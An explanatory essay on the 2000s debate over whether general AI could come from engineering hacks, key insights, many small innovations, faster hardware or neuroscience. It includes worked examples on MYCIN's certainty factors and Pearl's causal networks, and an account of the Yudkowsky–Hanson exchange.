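# Can general intelligence be built from engineering hacks? The arguments against, and the case from faster hardware and neuroscience

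## The dispute and the terms it used

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of science and engineering that tries to make intelligent machines, mostly computer programs. In the 2000s nearly every AI program that worked did one job, such as playing chess or filtering email. Researchers disagreed about whether more work of the same kind would ever produce a machine with a person's general abilities.

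John McCarthy, who helped found the field in the 1950s, described the disagreement in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a guide for the general public. He wrote that a few people expected to reach human-level intelligence by writing large numbers of programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts. Most researchers thought the field needed new fundamental ideas, and McCarthy added that nobody could predict a date for this reason. His account leaves out a smaller group, many of them futurists, who thought faster computers and brain science would bring human-level intelligence at a roughly predictable time, whether or not the theory advanced.

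### What programs could do, and where they stopped

The main example was chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. McCarthy said that beating a champion this way required examining 200 million positions per second, and he thought chess programs were substituting computation for understanding. Go, the Chinese and Japanese board game, seemed to support this view. Human Go players divide the board into groups of stones, analyze each group, and then work out how the groups affect each other. Nobody knew how to program that, and Go programs played very badly.

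Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig listed more successes in the 2009 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in a passage that a blog later reposted as *What can AI do today?* (2020). A driverless Volkswagen named Stanley won a 132-mile desert race in 2005, and in 2007 a car named Boss drove in traffic around a closed air force base. Learning algorithms classified more than a billion messages a day as spam. A program translated Arabic headlines into English using a statistical model built from sample translations and two trillion words of English text, though nobody on the team spoke Arabic. In *Progress with AI* (2010), a post on his blog dw2, the mobile software veteran David Wood adds Google's search engine to the list. He also mentions a common complaint among researchers that people stopped calling a technique AI once it became useful.

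Expert systems were an older kind of program, built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as rules of the form "if condition A holds, do X." MYCIN, from 1974, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. McCarthy reports that it did better than medical students and practicing doctors, as long as its users respected its limits. Those limits were severe, because MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms and treatments but no representation of patients, doctors, hospitals, death, or events happening in time, so the user had to supply the common sense. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research told the journalist Gary Anthes that such systems were "fragile" because they could not adapt to conditions their programmers had not foreseen.

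Nearly all other programs lacked common sense too. Douglas Lenat, who had been building a huge database of everyday knowledge called Cyc since 1984, complained in Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* that computers lacked basic facts, such as that rain makes people wet and that parents are older than their children. McCarthy observed that programs already had some abilities that people develop only in their teens, but lacked some that two-year-olds have. Programs also could not understand language well enough to learn much by reading.

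A program built for one task or field is usually called *narrow AI*. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a machine that can learn and carry out roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The term spread through a book by Goertzel and Pennachin, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), which defines it more loosely as a system that has some self-understanding and autonomy, solves varied problems in varied settings, and learns to solve problems unknown when it was created. They avoided the phrase "human-level" because human ability varies so much from task to task that the level is hard to define.

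### Failed forecasts and AI winters

AGI was the original goal of AI research, and the field's founders expected to reach it quickly. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually considered the start of the field, asked for ten people and two months, and predicted a significant advance on problems such as language and self-improvement. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science around 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

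Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of these forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, and found that people often exaggerate how wild they were. Simon's much-quoted prediction that machines would do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years comes from a passage in which he also expected people to keep the advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face service. The most embarrassing quotation, in which Marvin Minsky predicts a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 *Life* article full of errors. Minsky denied saying it, but enough of the optimism in the field was real to do damage.

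An *AI winter* is a period when disappointed funders withdraw money from AI research. The US government cancelled its machine translation projects after a 1966 committee saw no prospect of usable translation of general scientific text. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that many successful AI methods would become impractically slow on real problems, because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively with problem size. Britain then ended AI funding at all but a few universities. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, cut its AI funding at about the same time. Historians disagree about how severe this first winter was, and one whom Muehlhauser cites calls 1975 to 1985 a boom.

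Funding returned for expert systems. One of them, R1, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a warning that some older researchers gave at a panel in 1984, and the slump came at the end of the decade. Muehlhauser judges that this second wave of hype was mostly about narrow commercial programs, since few experts after 1973 still talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. By the 2000s, according to Goertzel and Pennachin, work on AGI had a reputation somewhat like that of work on perpetual motion machines.

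The failures show that the forecasters were overconfident, but each side in the later dispute could explain them in its own way. McCarthy thought that the field had lacked ideas, while Lenat thought that programs had lacked common knowledge. The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed slow computers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that AI researchers' computers were stuck at about one million instructions per second until around 1990, and that robots began to manage long, fast drives once the speeds rose.

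### Three complaints about engineering hacks

An *engineering hack* is a fix that makes a program work on the cases at hand without a general explanation of why it works. For example, a programmer might block every email containing the name of a certain drug. The filter works until spammers misspell the name, and then the programmer adds the misspelling. The statistical filters that replaced such rules are harder to classify. Their programmers have a theory of why learning from examples works but no theory of spam, just as the Arabic translation team had no theory of Arabic.

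"You can't get to AGI with hacks" therefore combines at least three different claims. One is that quick work will fail because the job needs decades of labor. Another is that work will fail if nobody understands the principles of intelligence. A third is that parts built separately, each for its own task, will not combine into a general mind. People often held more than one of these claims, but it is possible to hold any one without the others.

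Lenat, for example, held only the speed claim. His *Computers versus Common Sense* identifies the missing ingredient as "millions of pieces of general knowledge", and a large staff had been typing such pieces into Cyc for over twenty years. This work is slow by design and very piecemeal. It needs a logical language to write the facts in, but no theory of how minds work.

McCarthy held the theory claim without the other two. In a 1977 interview that Muehlhauser found, he said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years. Since he allowed for five years, he did not think the work had to be slow. He also did not object to progress in parts. He described intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, some of which researchers already understood.

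*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), is an example of the piecemeal claim. Bostrom doubted that entering facts into Cyc by hand would lead to general intelligence, and thought a brain-like network that learns from cameras, microphones and contact with people was more promising. He suspected that the brain uses very few learning rules, perhaps only two or three, and thought that machines could surpass the best human minds within the first third of the 21st century. His plan requires some theory, because engineers would need to know the brain's learning rules and initial layout, but they could copy both without being able to explain why the rules and layout produce intelligence.

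Goertzel and Pennachin wanted to build AGI in the short term, yet they made both the claim about theory and the claim about piecemeal work. They argued that the best way to build one part of a mind in isolation is often quite different from the best way to build it inside a whole system, so solving subproblems separately achieves less than people think. They also blamed the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan announced in 1981 to build intelligent computers, on pure engineering without a theory of mind. One failed project is weak evidence, and they concede that much of the field drew a different lesson from it, that the mistake was trying to put all the pieces together.

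Much of the argument over hacks was about how many *key insights* and how many *small innovations* AGI would need. A key insight is a general principle that replaces many special-case rules. The usual example is probability theory, which Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks (diagrams of which events depend on which, and how strongly) brought into AI in place of ad hoc rules for uncertain reasoning. A small innovation is a modest improvement in method or knowledge that adds a little capability and seldom carries over to other tasks.

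### Computing power and the two kinds of bound

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who observed in 1965 that the density of components on a microchip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. Bostrom points out that people use the name loosely, sometimes for density and sometimes for speed, and proposes to apply it to computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Growth depends heavily on the doubling time. If power doubles every *T* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* years. Over a decade, that is a factor of about 1,000 for a doubling time of one year, 100 for eighteen months, and 32 for two years. Moore's law is a trend, not a law of nature, and Bostrom did not trust it more than about fifteen years ahead.

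People compared computers with brains by counting operations. The usual measure of a computer's speed is *FLOPS*, floating-point operations per second, where a floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. (Moravec used a similar but different unit, millions of instructions per second, or MIPS.) The brain has nearly 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and each has several thousand synapses, the junctions through which it affects other neurons. Multiplying the number of synapses by the rate of signaling gives one rough figure for the brain's operations per second, and the estimates in Bostrom's paper run from 10^14 to 10^17. *Hardware parity* is the point at which a computer matches the chosen estimate.

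People have used hardware parity to argue for two kinds of bound on when AGI will arrive, and the two arguments need different premises. A *lower bound on arrival* is a date before which we should not expect AGI, because something it needs is still missing. An *upper bound on arrival* is a date by which we should expect AGI if the stated assumptions hold, because at least one route will have worked by then.

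Hardware sets a lower bound only if fast hardware is *necessary*. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that the pace of AI progress depends on how quickly researchers get faster machines, and that AI "must wait for the power to become more affordable", which he expected in the 2020s. McCarthy disagreed, because he thought the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, if only people knew how to program them. Wood cites a calculation by Geordie Rose, of the computer company D-Wave, that shows how much a better algorithm can make up for a slow machine. A 2007 supercomputer running a 1977 algorithm would need ten years to factor a 75-digit number, while a 1977 Apple II running a 2007 algorithm would need three years. But factoring is a narrow and well-understood problem, and nobody knew whether better algorithms could make up for slow hardware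 to a similar degree in building intelligence.

For an upper bound, fast hardware has to be *sufficient*, or nearly so, and on its own it plainly isn't. Someone still has to supply the software. Bostrom's answer was that neuroscience would provide enough of the design. The fallback was *whole brain emulation*, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain's structure as a computer program. (Bostrom's paper also uses the words "upper bound" and "lower bound", but for when sufficient hardware will arrive, which is a different matter from when AGI will.)

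Someone can think that the lower bound has passed and still have no upper bound. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came close to this position in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009). He wrote that computer power was unlikely to be the obstacle any longer, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He also gave a date, but he based it on his expectations for machine learning and neuroscience as well as on the speed of computers.

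Those who called for new ideas thought existing methods lacked some general principle of intelligence, and that AGI would have to wait until somebody found it. Those who favored many small improvements thought there was no such shortcut, and that general ability would build up slowly from many modest methods and pieces of knowledge. The hardware camp thought computing power determined the rate of progress, and that capable programs would follow once researchers had affordable computers on the scale of the brain. The neuroscience camp saw the brain as a working design for general intelligence that engineers could borrow from without first inventing a complete theory.

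## The case that general intelligence needs new ideas

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the fullest version of this case in blog posts from 2007 and 2008. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In one post he replied to the economist Robin Hanson, who had cited the veteran AI researcher Roger Schank to support the view that progress would come from many small innovations. Yudkowsky thought researchers were trying to build intelligence without understanding it, and that this was why their programs grew more complicated but not more general.

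### The engineers who could not add

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Artificial Addition*, imagines a world in which people can add in their heads but don't know how they do it. Their pocket calculators contain a table of sums for numbers from zero to one hundred, which experts type in by hand. Entering two hundred plus two hundred returns an error. The best experts think it will take at least a century to build a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

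Everyone in this world has a remedy. Some want to type in more sums. Others want a calculator that learns sums by looking at sets of apples, as children do, or by reading the web. Some would evolve a calculator, wait until calculators are as powerful as brains, or scan a brain and copy what it does.

Readers can see that the experts are missing the rule for carrying, and typing more entries into a table will not give it to them. Numbers have an internal structure, so someone who knows how to carry needs only the hundred sums of single digits to add numbers of any length. A table for zero to one hundred has 10,201 entries, and a table for numbers up to a million would need about a trillion.

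Without the story, the argument has roughly four premises:

- A program can only play back what its designers put in, unless they know how to make it produce such knowledge for itself.
- A general intelligence has to deal with more situations than designers can list, and the situations affect each other.
- A small number of principles would produce the right answers across these situations, as carrying does for sums.
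- Researchers do not yet have all of these principles, and they cannot get around their ignorance with more facts, faster computers or a clever training scheme.

If all four premises are true, each patch fixes one case but brings general intelligence hardly any closer. The premises about playback and unlisted situations are hard to dispute for hand-written programs such as expert systems. The other two are about ideas that nobody had found yet, so Yudkowsky had to argue for them from history. His examples were probability theory, as an account of how to weigh evidence, and Pearl's graphical models, both insights that he thought had already ended long runs of patching.

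### Counting the same report twice

The designers of MYCIN, the expert system for blood infections, had a practical reason to avoid probability theory. Programmers of the time usually made it manageable by assuming that a patient had exactly one of the listed diseases, and that the symptoms were independent of each other once the disease was known. As David Heckerman explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, these assumptions were often wrong. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan therefore invented the *certainty factor*, a number between −1 and 1 for how much a piece of evidence raises or lowers belief in a hypothesis. When two pieces of evidence with positive factors *a* and *b* supported the same hypothesis, MYCIN combined them like this:

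*a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

The second piece of evidence closes a fraction *b* of the gap between *a* and certainty. The rule looks sensible because the result never exceeds 1 and the order of the evidence doesn't matter. Two reports with factors of 0.6 each give 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84.

But suppose the second report only repeats the first, as in Heckerman's example of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Someone learns from radio, television and a newspaper that thousands have died, then finds out that all three reports came from the same source. The person should be less confident, but the rule gives the same number as before. With factors of 0.6, a third copy of the report raises the total to 0.936, and ten copies raise it to 0.9999.

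Probability theory measures the strength of a report by its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of getting the report if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds on the hypothesis are the old odds times this ratio. Heckerman showed that a positive certainty factor can be read as 1 − 1/λ, where λ is the likelihood ratio. A factor of 0.6 then means a ratio of 2.5. For example, a report has this ratio if it appears 50% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Two such reports, if independent, have a combined ratio of 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, which gives a certainty factor of 1 − 1/6.25 = 0.84. MYCIN's rule gives the same answer, so it is correct for independent reports.

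For other reports, we need to know how likely the second one was *given that the first had appeared*. A pure copy was certain to appear whether the hypothesis is true or false, so its ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence. Suppose instead that the second newspaper copies the first half the time and otherwise investigates for itself. Its report will then follow the first one 75% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 60% of the time if it is false, for a ratio of 1.25. The last column of the table shows the updated probability of a hypothesis that had a 10% probability before either report.

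| Second report | Its likelihood ratio | Combined factor, MYCIN | Combined factor, probability theory | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.5 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 41% |
| Copies the first half the time | 1.25 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 26% |
| Always copies the first | 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 22% |

A programmer could patch MYCIN's rule with an exception for news reports that share a source, but would then need another for two lab tests on the same contaminated sample, and so on. Probability theory specifies what information is needed in all these cases and exactly how to use it, though somebody still has to find out who copied whom. The independence that MYCIN's rule assumes is rarely present in practical applications, as Heckerman (1985) noted in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*.

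In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), J. Barclay Adams showed that a substantial part of MYCIN's scheme was equivalent to probability theory with unstated assumptions of independence. He also found that ranking hypotheses by certainty factor could put them in the wrong order. If the evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%, their certainty factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher. Shortliffe and Buchanan had tried to build an alternative to probability theory but unintentionally rebuilt much of it. Adams took this as a sign that it is hard to invent a consistent alternative, which fits Yudkowsky's view that anything that weighs evidence well must at least approximate probability theory.

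MYCIN nevertheless worked. Adams thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and he expected the same method to do worse in many other fields. This partly supports the argument about patches, since the hack was good enough for a narrow program but hard to extend. Shortliffe himself came to favor the replacement. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman concluded that belief networks, another name for Pearl's Bayesian networks, overcome many of the limits of certainty factors.

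### When exceptions pile up

Graphical models helped with a different problem, which came from logic. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, but in everyday reasoning it can. As McCarthy puts it, we may infer that a bird can fly, then take this back when we hear that it is a penguin. From the 1970s on, McCarthy and others developed *non-monotonic* logics, which let a program draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it later. The best known is default logic.

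In *What's in a Default?*, James Delgrande, who worked on these logics, calls the usual method of the 1980s and 1990s "test-and-refine". Researchers proposed a mechanism, showed that it handled a set of troublesome examples, and modified it when others turned up. For instance, default logic had no built-in preference for the rule about penguins over the rule about birds, so the programmer had to specify which rule took priority.

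Pearl (1987) illustrated one source of the trouble with a story about a boy named Joe. Suppose a program has the default rule that a child who can read and write is over seven. If the program learns that Joe can recite Shakespeare, it should infer that he can probably read and is therefore probably over seven. If it learns instead that Joe's father is a professor of English, it should again infer that Joe can probably read, but conclude nothing about his age. In default logic the two cases have the same form, because in both a new fact triggers "Joe can read," which triggers "Joe is over seven."

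Adding "unless his father is a professor of English" to the rule would fix this case, but Pearl objected that every rule would need an unmanageable number of such exceptions. The exception also makes the rule fail in cases it used to handle. If a test shows that Joe reads like a ten-year-old, he is probably over seven whatever his father does, but the exception blocks that conclusion.

Pearl's solution was to keep track of the direction of causation. Reciting Shakespeare is a result of being able to read, while having a professor for a father is a possible cause of it. If a program believes in an effect only because it knows of a cause, it may predict further effects but should not infer other causes. With this rule, nobody has to list each exception in advance. For example, if the sprinkler was on last night, the grass is probably wet, and so are the shoes of anyone who walked on it, but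 this is no reason to think that it rained. Similarly, if a car won't start because its starter burned out, there is no need to blame the battery. But if the only evidence is that the driver's wife says the car won't start, the battery could still be the cause.

Pearl admitted that a program needs some measure of strength as well as the direction of causation. A burned-out starter should stop the program from inferring a battery fault, but a father's profession should not cancel good evidence that Joe is over seven. A Bayesian network handles both cases because it attaches probabilities to the causal links.

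Heckerman shows this with a burglar alarm, an example Yudkowsky also uses. A burglary or an earthquake can set off the alarm. Two neighbors may phone to say they hear it, and the radio may report an earthquake. In Heckerman's network, the probability of a burglary starts at 1 in 10,000. If both neighbors phone, then by his numbers it rises to about 16 in 10,000. If the radio then reports an earthquake, it falls to about 6 in 10,000, because the earthquake may explain the alarm. If the radio reports an earthquake but nobody knows whether the alarm went off, the probability stays at 1 in 10,000.

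A system of certainty factors can't easily do this. If the programmer adds a rule that an earthquake makes burglary less likely, the program will apply it even when nobody has mentioned the alarm. To get every case right, the programmer needs a separate rule for each combination of observations, which is eight rules for three yes-or-no observations and more than a million for twenty. Heckerman's network contains no rule connecting earthquakes to burglaries. It has six yes-or-no variables and needs twelve probabilities, while a full table would need 63.

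These cases are good evidence that engineers can keep patching for a long time when they lack a principle that would make it unnecessary. They are weaker evidence about how such principles arise. Bayes' theorem was two centuries old when Shortliffe and Buchanan started work, and Heckerman traces the networks back to papers from 1921 and 1961. The basic ideas were available, but AI researchers lacked a practical way to use them in a large program.

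Pearl's ideas did not make default logic obsolete either. Looking back after thirty years, Delgrande lists successes in planning, diagnosis and databases. He argues that probability theory does not fully capture what a default is, because "birds fly" does not mean "most birds fly," but he concedes that "getting the inferences right" is still a general problem. Bochman (2023), in *Default Logic as a Species of Causal Reasoning*, showed how to translate between default logic and a logic of causes, and how to treat Pearl's causal models as default theories. Default logic could apparently express much of the causal knowledge that its users had been leaving out.

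### McCarthy, Minsky and Dreyfus

McCarthy thought ideas were missing whenever people did a task better than computers, or computers needed a huge amount of computation to do as well as people. In either case, he held, the programmers did not understand the mechanisms that the task requires. This is why Deep Blue did not impress him much. Chess was supposed to be a simple case for AI to learn from, as the fruit fly was for genetics. But he complained that competition had taken over, as if geneticists had spent the years after 1910 breeding fruit flies to win races.

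McCarthy also doubted that learning programs could get around the problem. A program can learn only what its way of representing information can express, and he thought nearly all learning systems of the time were very limited in this respect. In the slides for a talk, he says that "more of the same" won't produce human-level AI, and gives three examples: computers a thousand times faster, more facts of the same kind in Cyc, and bigger neural nets (programs loosely modeled on networks of brain cells). He also doubted that much of the research aimed at short-term payoffs was on any path to human-level AI, and said the researchers did not claim it was.

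McCarthy's test for missing ideas is too strong, though. Some tasks may require a lot of computation because no shortcut exists, and his test would count every one of them as a sign of ignorance.

Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory with McCarthy in 1959, was harsher. "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s," he said in a speech at Boston University, according to a Wired News story that a member of a futurist mailing list reposted as *MINSKY Grumbles* (Spudboy100, 2003). Minsky accused researchers of giving up on a fully autonomous thinking machine, while programs still lacked basic notions such as water being wet and fire being hot. In notes for a 2008 talk, *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, he wrote that no program could tell a dog from a cat or answer questions that four-year-olds can. He partly blamed incentives, writing that AI researchers hide limitations to keep investors,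 whereas a physicist can win a Nobel Prize for finding the flaws in a theory.

Minsky and Yudkowsky agreed that the field was avoiding the hard problem, but they expected different solutions. Minsky thought a household robot would need a lot of commonsense knowledge and many "Ways to Think." This sounds more like a large collection of parts than a few compact principles.

Decades earlier, Minsky had also given one of the best defenses of hacks. In a passage cited in a New York Review of Books review of Hubert Dreyfus's work, he suggested that researchers might need experience with working intelligent systems, "based if necessary on ad hoc mechanisms," before they could design more economical ones. On this view, hacks are a way to find the principles. The history of certainty factors partly supports this view. Adams and Heckerman learned what the rule assumed by studying a program that worked,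 and Heckerman's criticisms showed what a better method would have to do.

Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, thought that even the successes were misleading. He accused the field of the *first-step fallacy*, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel for the mistake of assuming that an early success is the first step on a route to the goal. Someone who climbs a hill gets closer to the sky, but that doesn't mean more climbing will get them there. Dreyfus went further than the others, because he saw no reason to believe that AI was possible at all. As early as 1965, according to *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, he advised that nothing could be done "directly" toward machines with human-like intelligence, and recommended that researchers work on combining the strengths of people and computers instead.

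Dreyfus was right that a champion chess program does not show how far away a generally intelligent one is. But some first steps do lead to the goal, and the first-step fallacy gives us no way to tell which ones. If early success does not show how much work is left, early failure may not either.

### Does failure show that an idea is missing?

The long record of narrow programs is weak evidence that a key insight was missing, since slow computers, too few facts or too few small innovations could also explain it. How programs fail is more informative. A program that only lacks facts should get better as people add them. But if each new exception breaks cases that used to work, as in the story about Joe, the rules probably have the wrong form. Such failures are the best evidence for the argument from insight, but they come from particular methods, such as certainty factors and default logics,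 so they don't show that every part of intelligence has a hidden principle.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson brought up Sebastian Thrun's work on driverless vehicles. It was based on Bayesian methods, one of the insights Yudkowsky praised, but was still making ordinary, incremental progress. Yudkowsky had said in the post that probability theory and graphical models were far from sufficient, and that a project lacking some further insight would become a patchwork like the others. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since someone can attribute any disappointment to another missing insight.

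Another commenter pointed out that the argument works just as well if we say that researchers have been trying to build AI without understanding *consciousness*, and that they will fail until they face that mystery. Yudkowsky answered that this would be a fair criticism of someone trying to build an artificial consciousness. But engineers don't have to solve every mystery, since the programmers of Deep Blue built a machine that beat Kasparov without knowing how Kasparov thought, and he didn't explain how to recognize in advance which ones they do have to solve.

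Yudkowsky also conceded that some methods could work without insight if people pursued them long enough. Simulated evolution was one, though he thought it might take a computer the size of the Moon. He had separate objections to copying the brain. So he was claiming that building intelligence without understanding it would take enormous resources and tedious work, and how much it would take depends on which methods turn out to be available. A later post by an admirer of the parable, *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), concedes that the parable "aged not so well," since some of the approaches ridiculed in it resemble the way people built large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text.

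### Can we know that an insight exists before anyone finds it?

People build skyscrapers, guns and space shuttles, though evolution never selected their ancestors for building these things. Yudkowsky inferred that the brain must have some general method for solving new problems. Since the brain does not work by magic, he thought engineers should be able to recreate the method, perhaps in a purer form.

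This is a strong reason to think that general intelligence is possible, and it answers Dreyfus's doubts on that point better than any chess program could. It is a weaker reason to think that the method is simple, because evolution might have assembled general intelligence from thousands of separate tricks. Some commenters also doubted that individual brains account for so much of human achievement. One noted that anatomically modern humans lived for about 150,000 years before they showed signs of modern behavior, and another argued that people's achievements depend heavily on the culture they inherit.

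Yudkowsky's other argument came from the history of science. Stars, chemistry and life all seemed mysterious until scientists understood them, and that understanding made many things easier to do. Alchemists thought that making gold was just difficult, and did not know that they were missing the concept of an atom. He argued that intelligence may likewise look hopelessly messy only because we are ignorant about it.

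Hanson replied that some systems are just a mass of details and can be mastered only by mastering those details. In *Irreducible Detail*, he points out that some of our best general theories set limits on what general theories can do. Thermodynamics implies that getting precise information about a physical system takes a lot of resources, and if thermodynamics is right, no cleverer theory will change that. Finance theory suggests that the returns of a particular asset are usually very hard to predict.

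Hanson had proposed a rough test for AI ten years earlier, in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) answered in *Re: Singularity*. If most progress came from half a dozen big insights, Hanson wrote, someone should be able to fit them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. This was obviously not the case. The test is a bit unfair, since people can understand a principle and still need years of practice to use it well. Yudkowsky also never claimed that big insights were short. He said that Pearl's would not fit on a T-shirt and told his readers to read the book. But the test is still a problem for anyone who thinks that most progress comes from insights, because AI programmers must be learning something beyond the insights in those years of practice.

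Hanson also asked how often such insights occur and how many more AI would need, and he did not find the record encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that we should ask whether compact insights exist before asking whether anyone is likely to find them soon. Separating the questions is reasonable, but it means that we can't use a good argument that the insights exist to predict when AGI will arrive. McCarthy accepted this, which is why his range for its arrival ran from five to 500 years.

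The commenter who brought up driverless vehicles suggested that there are usually signs before a big discovery. Scientists knew that the sun and rocks in the ground were releasing energy decades before the atomic bomb, and Ada Lovelace saw the potential of general-purpose computers a century before anyone could build one. On this view, if an insight that would make AGI possible were close, researchers should have been able to say something specific about it. Yudkowsky thought that theoretical breakthroughs can come without warning, and that they look predictable only afterward.

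The parable about addition is persuasive because we already know how to carry. The engineers in the story don't, so typing in sums looks to them just like typing in a telephone directory, even though a short rule can replace the table of sums but not the directory. In the 2000s, nobody could show whether general intelligence was more like addition or more like the directory.

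## The case for many small improvements, slowly gathered

In 2008 the website Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about. Roger Schank, an emeritus professor of computer science and psychology at Northwestern University, chose AI in the essay that Hanson cited. Schank (2008), in *AI?*, recalls telling reporters in the 1970s and 1980s that machines would be as smart as people within his lifetime. He thought this was safe to say because nobody could ever tell him he was wrong. By 2008, he expected that no such machine would be built in his lifetime or his grandson's.

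### What the experts could not put into words

Schank thought expert systems failed because they relied on knowledge that experts could state. People speak properly without knowing how they do it, and they often decide first and work out their reasons later. An engineer who interviews an expert therefore collects explanations that may have little to do with how the expert makes decisions. As evidence, Schank noted that expert systems got slower as programmers added rules, whereas human experts get faster as they learn more.

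In Schank's account, human ability builds up from experience. A new event reminds people of earlier ones, through an index that they learn to make and use unconsciously, and the reminder helps them do better than last time. Learning to make good decisions this way takes twenty years or more. Schank thought that early AI researchers were wrong to focus on chess, because chess players plan methodically and people in general don't. He thought a machine that reasoned like a person would need its own goals, intuitions and personality. It would even need to dream, since he assumed that dreaming plays some part in unconscious reasoning.

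He still believed that researchers could build very intelligent machines, but only for particular fields, and he called these *specialized intelligences*. One for the shipping industry would store a record of every past accident and its cause. Another would help presidents by finding past government decisions relevant to the current problem. He did not consider that one general-purpose program might do both jobs.

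Schank's essay supports the case for small innovations only indirectly. He doesn't count innovations or say how fast they arrive, and his complaint that nobody knows how people index their memories also fits McCarthy's view that the field lacked ideas. Schank does give a reason to expect slow work even after someone has the right idea, because a machine that learns as people do might need decades' worth of experience. But a machine might get through that experience much faster than a person.

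Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research before turning to economics, described Schank's outlook as the standard one among the field's old-timers. They thought that AI mostly needed many small innovations, and that they knew roughly how fast the field accumulated these and how many it would take to get near human level. People who looked for big innovations mostly found the same old ideas, which added little compared with many small innovations. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Hanson that he and Peter Norvig had tried to explain this view at a recent conference of futurists, without much success.

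### How much is experience worth?

Yudkowsky did not trust older researchers' forecasts. He thought Schank had made one prediction out of hope and another out of disappointment, and had not reasoned carefully about either. A lifetime of research might have taught Schank a lot about the mind, but predicting the next several decades was a different skill. Yudkowsky also thought that many older researchers were working with obsolete tools.

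Hanson answered that people like Schank had far more experience trying to build general AI, and that people find it hard to say exactly where such judgments come from, so a short, vague argument may have a lot of evidence behind it. He did not think Schank's youthful optimism made his later judgment worthless. As for age, Schank, Brooks and Norvig were all still working, and Hanson assumed they kept up with the field. He guessed Yudkowsky would not defer to people younger than himself, and that in twenty years Yudkowsky's idea of the best age would be twenty years higher. Yudkowsky replied that he expected to be past his best at forty.

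Hanson was right that experience counts, but it counts for more in the old-timers' estimate of how fast innovations arrive than in their estimate of how many general intelligence requires. Someone who has worked in a field for twenty years has seen how fast innovations arrive, but nobody had seen any field reach general intelligence.

The failure of Schank's first prediction is also not much of a reason to believe his second. In *Disappointment in the Future*, Yudkowsky reviewed old predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, such as highways that guide cars by themselves. He warned readers not to conclude from them that technology is naturally slow. He thought they showed that forecasters often can't get the information they need, which is a problem for pessimists too.

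### Many small insights, a few large ones

Hanson (1998) proposed his one-page test for big insights in *Singularity*. He added that Lenat, whose work Yudkowsky admired, had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins.

Yudkowsky replied the same day by summarizing several of the insights in about a line each. One was that neural nets capture a pattern in many small trainable elements, so nobody has to program it explicitly. He compared these summaries to general relativity, which he stated in two sentences that take years to understand. He thought a student who spends those years is learning one very complex insight, not a lot of little ones.

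Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected a few large innovations and many small ones. Yudkowsky cited a theory in biology that adaptation involves a few major mutations and many more minor ones. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of how well their predictions had done, reports that Hanson thought insights probably follow something like a power law. But under a power law, most of the progress could come from either the few large innovations or the many small ones. Suppose that AGI needs 1,000 innovations, and that the *k*th largest adds 1/*k*^*a* as much as the largest. The ten largest then supply 94% of the total if *a* is 2, 39% if *a* is 1, and 8% if *a* is ½. Yudkowsky's guess of about ten key insights fits the first case and Hanson's picture of thousands of small ones fits the last, but neither had a measurement to show which was right.

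In 2010 Hanson argued instead by comparing minds with cities. The land around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how the city was organized, and nobody understood at a deep level why it worked so well. Yet nobody worries that a genius will discover the theory of cities and use it to build a city vastly better than all others. Cities work well because people have got many details right, and each part depends on many others, which makes a complete redesign very risky. Hanson thought the same was true of minds. He called progress "lumpy" if it came in a few big jumps. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview with the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, he doubted that AI would be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning.

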